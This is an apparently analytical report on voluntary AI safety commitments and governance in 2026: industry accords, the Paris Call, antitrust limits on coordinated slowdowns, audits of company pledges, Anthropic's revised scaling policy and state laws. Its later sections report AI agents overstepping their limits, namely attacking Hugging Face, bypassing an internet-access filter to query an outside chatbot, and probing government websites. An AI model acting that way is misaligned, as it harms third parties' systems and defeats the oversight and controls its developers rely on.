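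The companies took as their model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private body funded by brokerage firms, but the law requires nearly every firm that deals with the public to belong to it. It can fine members or expel them from the business, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. In terms of the five conditions, FINRA's coverage and consequences come from the state. A copy without state backing would have the committees and the rulebook, but it would need to give developers some other reason to join or to accept a penalty. Stan notes that nobody has set out what enforcement powers the new body would have.

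The companies did not originally plan to leave the government out. A draft executive order would have created a joint public and private regulator, but it failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The most detailed public summary of The Information's reporting is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. In this account, the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia publicly opposed it, and the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government took further action.

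The choice of staff could affect whether people trust the body. The working group discussed several candidates for its leading posts, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. For scientific adviser it considered Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Nobody had yet approached some of the candidates. Barnes would bring independence from the developers, but appointing Christiano would raise doubts about the body's independence, however good his work is.

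The group had also not decided whether the body should test models itself. The US Commerce Department already has a unit for this, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but some members thought it had too few resources. A second tester might help, but unless the two testers agreed on who tested what, it might also let a developer choose whichever was easier to satisfy.

李 cites a sceptic who had been involved with the Frontier Model Forum and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by founding a new organisation, which does not necessarily solve the problem. The objection has some weight, because Google and Facebook (now Meta) helped found one forum in 2016, Google helped found another in 2023, and Google was planning a third in 2026.

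### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives, who were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Opposition from two of the signatories, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, had reportedly stalled the official regulator.

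The Accord fits on one page and has four layers:

- controls inside the company that monitor what its models can do and stop them from entering other people's systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

The accord's weak point is that each company sets the standard for its own audit. Under the wording in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". One developer's software might raise an alarm whenever an agent contacts any outside computer, while another's might wait until the agent had contacted a thousand. Both developers could pass if their alarms worked. Business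 Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories have no common auditor and no single testing method. Responsible Care's compulsory audits had the same fault, and they had no detectable effect on emissions.

The signatories did promise to meet regularly and set common standards, which could fix this. Officials met the companies on 3 December, and the White House announced dates (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. The auditors will therefore start about a month before they have minimum standards to audit against. That may not matter much, since they could help improve the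 standards.

These dates make the Accord easier to check than most voluntary texts. By February, anyone will be able to ask each of the six companies which auditor it has hired. The answer won't show whether the audit is any good, but a company with no auditor would stand out. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms at the time as press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves. The December meeting added a little outside pressure to the self-policing.

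### The Paris Call, clause by clause

President Macron held the Paris meeting on 9 November, with many participants joining by video. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei, and Microsoft's president Brad Smith took part. Macron's office posted the declaration, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), that evening, so officials had probably written most of it before the discussion began.

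The table follows the wording in Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

| Subject | What the signatories accept | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and risk management | All will establish a common framework | Commitment, with no date and nobody in charge |
| Results of evaluations | All will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository | Commitment, but "non-sensitive" has no definition |
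| Safety standards | All will ensure strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise | Commitment, but it needs such standards to exist |
| Liability for large-scale damage | Governments see a need for clear law | Recognised |
| Capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers will disclose them | Commitment |
| Independent evaluation | Developers will support it | Heavily qualified |
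| Shutting models down | Developers will build mechanisms for this, including for training and internal use | Commitment, for operations within their control |
| Removal of safeguards by others | Developers see the risk | Recognised |
| Monitoring, internal testing and protection for internal researchers | Developers see their importance | Recognised |
| Governance inside companies | Developers will work on a clear structure with independent oversight | Commitment to work on it |
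| Serious incidents | All see value in common categories and timely sharing | Recognised |
| A mechanism for cooperation on incidents | All see value in exploring whether one would help | Recognised |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer confidential channels | Commitment |

The clause on independent evaluation has the most qualifications. Developers promise to support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The reference to existing practices matters more than the repeated "appropriate", because a developer that already lets evaluators in can carry on, and one that doesn't can argue that outside evaluation isn't consistent with its existing practice. The clause therefore seems unlikely to change what developers do.

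By contrast, the clause on safety standards sounds very demanding. Signatories commit to strict compliance throughout a model's life, with oversight by national authorities and independent evaluation. How much this requires depends on the country. The European Union has a law that developers must follow, but it applies whether or not they sign a declaration. Congress has not yet passed binding safety standards for frontier models, so the promise requires little in the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. It could become important if Congress passed such standards, because both companies have publicly accepted the principle.

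The shutdown clause is the best of the developers' promises. It is specific enough for an evaluator to check, and it covers training and internal use, where that summer's incidents happened. But it only requires developers to have a shutdown mechanism. The signatories did not agree on when they would have to use it, and OpenAI had already paused some of its training that summer without a declaration. In the Barrett and Dannenberg experiments, pledges mostly failed when people didn't know where the danger began. Without an agreed trigger, each developer has to judge the danger by itself while competing with a close rival.

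In the heading on reporting, the signatories are "committed" to information sharing, reporting and early warning, but in the details they only recognise the value of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Governments make the firm promise in this part, which is to offer whistleblowers a safe channel. That could be quite useful, since the European Commission has complained of learning about some incidents from the press.

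CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the declaration has no means of enforcement. Stanciuc also notes that it sets no shared risk limits. The text supports both criticisms. A defender could reply that a one-day meeting could not be expected to produce limits, and that they belong in the promised common framework. That defense would be stronger if the declaration had set a date for the framework.

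### Which signatures, on which day

The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, names six countries, ten companies, and four civil society and research organisations, including LawZero, the safety organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to the Canadian list, the declaration is open to new endorsements.

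The Dutch government's list of 10 November has nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also has nine companies, without the Japanese developer Sakana AI, and doesn't mention civil society. This list is the better one to use because it is later, although neither government explains why the lists differ.

The Canadian version also leaves out the word "verification". In the French and Dutch versions, the participants agreed that results were urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The word appears only in the introduction, so no commitment depends on it.

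Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign in Paris. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion, so the American government had heard the arguments before it stayed out. Google and Meta had signed Trump's Accord in Washington six weeks earlier. Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed only in Paris. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed both documents.

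Coverage therefore looks better if one counts companies that have signed at least one of the two texts, but the texts contain different commitments, and neither set of signatories can hold the other to its promises. No Chinese developer has signed either text. If developers in the United States believe a Chinese rival is close behind, this gap may matter more to them than all the others.

### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

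Antitrust law, the American term for competition law, forbids certain agreements between rivals. US courts treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal almost automatically. They judge most other cooperation, including most technical standards, by weighing its benefits against the harm to competition. A shared test for dangerous capabilities looks like a technical standard, but an agreement to release new models more slowly looks a lot like a limit on output.

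Safety is a difficult defence to use in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The case for pacing also starts from the claim that competition makes a product more dangerous. AI developers could argue that their agreement is different because it would be about catastrophic risk, not prices, but a cautious company lawyer would worry.

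Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would let them slow down together.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption are asking for barriers against new competitors, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". He presented this as his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In August he had called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and cited new models nearly every week as evidence that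 the market was healthy (Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026)). Amodei, by contrast, saw these rapid releases as the danger.

Other officials were more open to cooperation but no more supportive of an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their views. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate work on safety and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Lehane of OpenAI also thought the three companies could talk about safety without a waiver.

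Much of this disagreement comes from not specifying what the companies would discuss. The officials often cite a 2014 policy statement in which the FTC and the Justice Department said that sharing technical information on cyber threats is unlikely to raise antitrust problems. The statement is a good precedent for telling a rival about a newly discovered way to break a model's safeguards. But Mondaq cautions that it may not cover coordination on the pace of development or the timing of releases, which is what Amodei wanted. Lehane's claim that talking is legal is therefore compatible with Amodei's claim that agreeing to slow down might not be.

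A favorable statement from an agency would also protect the companies less than a law would. In the United States, customers and competitors can bring their own antitrust cases and claim three times their losses, even if the government approves of the cooperation. The government has sent conflicting signals as well. The White House reportedly told three competitors to agree on standards among themselves, and Trump signed an accord under which six companies will keep meeting to do so, but the FTC's chairman warned against giving such companies an exemption.

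In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, firms can pace without an agreement if each can see what the other is doing. An independent evaluator who published what each developer was doing might therefore achieve much of what Amodei wants, with less legal risk. But the same transparency also helps firms act as a cartel, holding back good products and keeping prices up without signing anything. A regulator who saw three leading developers delay their models at once would find it hard to tell whether they were pacing or colluding. It would help if the evaluator reported on safety tests but not on product plans.

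### Who gets shut out

Smaller developers had a more practical objection. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that the rules can't come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere later signed the Paris Call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. That was consistent with Gomez's objection, because governments took part in Paris and nobody had asked for a waiver.

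A safety standard can exclude competitors even when nobody intends it to. If an audit cost $5 million a year, a company with sales of $20 billion would hardly notice, but one with sales of $50 million would lose a tenth of its revenue. Open-weight developers publish a model's parameters so that anybody can run and alter it. They can't monitor or switch off copies on other people's computers, so a standard that required this would amount to a ban on open-weight models.

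Meta and many developers of open models would probably stay outside the planned Standards Authority's first round of evaluations, but a developer would come under its standards once its models reached a certain level of capability. This threshold is sensible because it ties the burden to the danger rather than to the company's size, though it limits coverage at the start. The Authority would choose the threshold itself, so three leading companies could have a large say in when a challenger has to start paying for audits. The seriousness of this problem will probably depend on the membership rules, which were still unsettled in September.

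In Paris, the signatories addressed open models mostly through wording. They acknowledged both the benefits of open development and the danger of people removing safeguards, and they limited the shutdown promise to operations a developer controls. An open-weight developer such as Mistral could therefore sign without changing its business.

The argument was still going on in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether a coordinated slowdown is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

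### Governments that chose to legislate

On 10 November, the day after the Paris meeting, Australia announced that it would pass a law requiring every frontier AI company that wants to operate there to keep its models secure, manage serious risks, publish a safety framework and report incidents quickly. Companies would also have to allow independent evaluation, without the qualifier "as appropriate". A new regulator would enforce these duties, with "significant penalties" for breaches. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) stresses that this is only a plan. The government has not published a bill, a starting date or a definition of the companies the law would cover.

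Australia was responding to its own incident, in which an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website. The government called the company's disclosure inadequate and released the recommendations of its review on the same day as the plan to legislate.

In a final report soon afterwards, a parliamentary committee recommended placing evaluators inside developers, with access similar to that of employees. It also suggested that regulators should not be able to use information a company was required to report to penalise it, though they could still investigate independently (Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026)). This would make some penalties harder to impose, but it may be worthwhile if regulators learn about more incidents, since a company that expects a fine for every incident it reports will be tempted to overlook some.

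American legislators have also proposed a way around the antitrust problem. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities may grow. If the government set that limit, rivals would not have to agree on it with each other, which would remove most of the legal difficulty. The bill is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. At the rate Ferguson described, developers would have released several dozen new models by then.

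## What AI developers did after they signed

It is too early to judge whether the signatories from the 2026 forums have kept their word. But AI developers accepted two earlier sets of promises, one at the White House in 2023 and one at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and researchers have since compared both with what the companies published about their own conduct.

### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to share information about dangers with governments and one another, and to protect their model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. The White House set no penalties and required no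 progress reports.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 companies. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. The promise to protect weights, for example, became three questions, about secure storage, detecting insider threats and limiting which staff have access. A company scored a point for a question if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Leaks and press reports did not count.

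Two researchers separately answered the 480 questions (30 for each company) and agreed on 76% of them. That isn't very high, since two people answering at random would agree on about half. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording. The whole team then discussed and settled the disputed answers.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22. Apple came last with 4, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

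| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can and can't do | 64% |
| Study risks to society | 55% |
| Share information on dangers | 53% |
| Red-team models | 35% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The paper has two figures for the last commitment because it gives the software company Palantir no points in one place and full marks in another. The lower figure fits better with the paper's statement that no company got full marks. The choice changes the overall average by less than a point.

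The high score at the top of the table is misleading because half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images, yet received full marks for a commitment that didn't apply to them. Without this commitment, the overall average falls to about 47%.

Every company described what its model could do, which it would probably have done anyway to attract customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had tested for every kind of risk named in the text. They were also the only two that could show they had shared non-public information with the American government, through agreements that let its AI Safety Institute test their models.

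### Not doing and not disclosing

A score of zero means only that the researchers found no evidence of compliance. A company that keeps 24 of the 30 promises but documents only 16 of them would get the same score, 53%, as one that keeps 16 and documents them all. The companies had promised to publish information under just one of the eight commitments, so a low score on the other seven doesn't prove that they broke a promise.

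A zero is stronger evidence of inaction on some questions than on others. A company that pays outsiders to find weaknesses wants them to know about the reward, so if the researchers found no sign of one, it probably didn't exist. Silence about how a company protects its model weights is harder to interpret, because publishing the details could help a thief. But for each of the three security questions, at least one company published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably have said more.

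The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. And since the researchers relied on companies' own documents, a company could score a point for a practice it described but mostly didn't carry out.

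In the audit, members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and other companies 41%. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that joined in September 2023. As with Responsible Care, these gaps may reflect only who joined, since the forum's members were large developers with their own safety teams. The audit includes no companies that refused to sign and no scores from before 2023, so it can't measure how much, if at all, the commitments raised scores such as OpenAI's 83%.

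A company could even argue that the July 2023 text required nothing of it, because the text covered only models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4, and several signatories may never have built one. The September version instead set the threshold at the company's own best model.

### A deadline in Seoul

Four developers agreed at Britain's first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, before the Seoul summit, three of them had not yet given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

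The Seoul commitments, which 16 companies accepted in May 2024, were easier to check. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Tech Monitor reported that the frameworks would set out the risks of powerful new models, and that companies would stop developing any model whose risks they could not reduce. More companies joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

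Judging by METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, ten of the original 16 signatories had published a framework by about March 2025, though xAI's was only a draft. IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai) had not. Mistral and Z.ai still had not published one in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, applied a stricter test by checking whether companies had met every part of the promise, and found that most had not. Its announcement, reprinted in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), lists Meta and xAI among those that fell short, although both had published a document.

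The Seoul commitments seem to have spread safety frameworks from the leading developers to the companies behind them. Anthropic had published its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months, so the three leaders were already doing what the summit asked. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counts 13 other signatories that still had to write one. Seven of them had done so by about March 2025, so the commitments had led to at most seven additional frameworks among the original signatories by then. Some of those may have been written anyway, because the EU's AI Act was about to require something similar. But several companies published theirs in the days around the Paris summit, so the deadline probably affected at least the timing.

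### What the frameworks commit companies to

A published framework is of little use unless it restricts what the company can do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). They found the commitments so vague that a reader often couldn't predict what a company would do, or tell afterwards whether it had kept them.

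Few frameworks include a numerical threshold that would settle whether a company must act. For example, a company might promise to add safeguards if a model "significantly" helps people make a biological weapon. If the model doubles a novice's chance of success from 1% to 2%, the company can call the increase insignificant, and nobody can show that it broke the promise.

In Seoul, 27 countries and the EU aimed to agree on shared thresholds and wanted proposals in time for the 2025 Paris summit, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The Paris Call of November 2026 still set no shared thresholds, so each developer sets its own threshold for what counts as dangerous.

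### Grading the companies

The most regular check on developers is a report card that the Future of Life Institute publishes about every six months. According to a summary by the institute (Future of Life Institute, 2026), competition may reward profit over safety, and the report card is meant to put some reputational pressure on companies to counter this.

The latest edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous capabilities to protecting whistleblowers. Staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent out a questionnaire, which five companies completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they liked. The overall score is the average of the six area scores, on a scale where an A is worth 4 and an F 0. The earlier scores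 come from Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 |

No company did better than a C+. The best grade for planning for AI that its developers could lose control of was a D+. The experts also found that no company had used human volunteers to test how much its current flagship model would help someone cause serious harm.

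Small changes in score between editions mean little, because the latest edition has two new indicators and a new expert. Larger changes can also mislead. xAI's score fell by nearly half, but this was the first time it had not returned the questionnaire, so some of the fall may reflect the missing response rather than worse conduct.

The Future of Life Institute admits that it can't verify companies' claims and often can't distinguish poor safety work from poor disclosure. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. The institute also isn't neutral. It campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and its indicators include whether a company has endorsed such a ban and whether it answered the institute's questionnaire. These are only two of the 37 indicators, but a developer could reasonably object that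 neither measures safety.

There is little evidence so far that the grades change what companies do. The three leaders' scores hardly moved, and the experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. In the pledge-and-review experiment, by contrast, public comparison at least led people to promise more.

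### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

The change at Anthropic attracted the most attention because its Responsible Scaling Policy had been the model for the other frameworks. Under the policy's if-then rules, if a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have certain safeguards in place. Anthropic originally wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when safety work falls behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

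The promise had exceptions, though many people took it to be unconditional. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how these exceptions grew. The first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. A footnote in the second version allowed it to lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

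Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- The company often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, but slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and by the time they finished there were more powerful models.
- Governments had done less than it expected, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety.
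- Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company. A report by the research organisation RAND said that protecting weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

These reasons all relate to competition. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement. Anthropic argued that if it alone stopped development, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

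The first reason is weaker than the others. Uncertainty about a threshold makes it harder to persuade rivals and governments to act, but it doesn't give Anthropic a reason to be less careful itself. The company had responded to uncertainty by adding safeguards early. Fear of falling behind explains the change much better.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added new duties. It will publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. It will also try to match any rival whose safeguards work better, if the cost is similar. The stronger safeguards that it once promised to adopt alone are now mostly recommendations to the whole industry.

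Williams and Freund point out a less obvious change, which is to Anthropic's default. Under the old policy, it started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals didn't have similar ones. Under the new policy, it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. If Anthropic knew exactly what its rivals were doing, the two policies might often lead to the same decision. When it doesn't know, it is more likely to carry on under the new policy than under the old one, which favoured caution.

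### Was it a broken promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said that it might do so if others didn't make similar commitments. He conceded that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself. A reader who commented on the post on the forum LessWrong said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company, and that he should hold it to account.

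Both accounts can be true. Anyone could read the footnote, but a company benefits when its promise sounds firmer than it is, and people who relied on the promise lose out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old rule. They also saw that the rule gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a halt. A company allowed to continue either way has less reason to hide what it finds. They worried mainly that other companies would weaken their promises without publishing more, and that Anthropic would still be assessing itself,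 since outsiders review its reports only in narrow circumstances.

A pledge can reasonably depend on what rivals do. The pledge in the model by Han and colleagues does, but there each developer can see who has accepted it and who cheats. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said by mid-2026 that they could support slowing down or pausing, provided that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms that others could verify. Nobody had defined what would trigger such a pause or who would decide when it ended, and no company had offered to go first. If every developer waits for the others, none of them will pause, even if they all honestly support doing so.

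### The pauses of summer 2026

A few weeks later, two of these companies each stopped some of their work without waiting for the other. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the highest danger level for cyberattacks in its own framework, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls (Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported a two-week pause in training OpenAI's latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

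In September, an OpenAI agent in training bypassed a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools (Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). The Associated Press linked the pause to different incidents, in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

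After the attacks by its models, Anthropic halted outside tests of their hacking abilities and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. It described these steps at the end of August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

These decisions were most likely responses to incidents, because most of them followed a particular failure within weeks. Anthropic's case also shows that a developer may pause without having promised to, since it had withdrawn its promise six months earlier. But OpenAI's framework probably had some influence on its decision in early August, because the company referred to a danger level it had defined in advance. Without that level, OpenAI could more easily have treated the test results as one more thing to monitor.

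Fear of regulators may have contributed to the pauses. The European Commission had just gained the power to fine developers, and Axios later reported that an American investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Employees may also have pressed for the pauses, but there is little public evidence that they did. NDTV reported that an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI, but that was in September, after Anthropic's pauses. Developers also had a simpler commercial reason to pause, because few customers want an agent that might attack somebody else's computers.

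The pauses are consistent with what the companies had said about stopping alone. Pausing for two weeks to repair a known fault is much easier for a developer than halting indefinitely until safety research catches up. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI gave up a planned release although no rival had agreed to do the same. But outsiders know about these pauses mainly from the companies' own statements, and could not easily have checked whether training had stopped.

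### From promise to state law

The White House commitments were supposed to last until regulation covered the same subjects. Congress passed no such law for frontier models, but some states did, and their laws included parts of what companies had promised. Anthropic says its policy and similar ones helped inform the laws in California and New York. The company has an interest in claiming this, but Williams and Freund, who don't work there, also describe these policies as a foundation for both laws.

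The table lists the promises alongside the provisions of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The details on incidents come from the Future of Life Institute.

| Earlier promise | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul, 2024) | Required for catastrophic risks | Required for catastrophic risks |
| Share information about dangers with governments (White House, 2023) | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it: section 22757.13(c)(1) | Report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred: section 1422(3)(a) |
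| The same promise, when someone may soon die or suffer serious injury | Tell an authority within 24 hours: section 22757.13(c)(2) | Tell an authority within 24 hours: section 1422(3)(b) |

California also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, according to Williams and Freund. The institute lists a third law, Illinois's SB 315, among the state rules that developers already face or will soon face.

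The duty to report incidents by a legal deadline probably adds the most, because it applies even to companies that have no policy of notifying outside bodies. In the White House audit, only two of 16 companies could show that they shared non-public information with the government. OpenAI told the institute in 2026 that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body.

However, the laws cover much less than the White House promise, which was vaguer. They define a critical safety incident as one of four things: a theft or leak of model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that leads to death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack caused no known injuries, which rules out the first and third, and the damage would be hard to call a catastrophe.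 A developer might therefore have had to report the attack only if its agents had deceived it and this showed that the risk had risen.

A state can make a developer publish a framework, but officials will find it hard to prove a breach if the text is as vague as the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues reviewed. Anthropic now has a separate document for its legal duties, the Frontier Compliance Framework. This makes it clearer which promises the law covers and leaves the company free to change the rest, including any promise to pause.

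The state laws may not last in their present form. New York adopted the RAISE Act in December 2025, the same month President Trump issued an order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but Congress could override the state laws. If it did so without replacing them, safety frameworks would become voluntary again in the United States, and developers could revise them as freely as Anthropic did in February.
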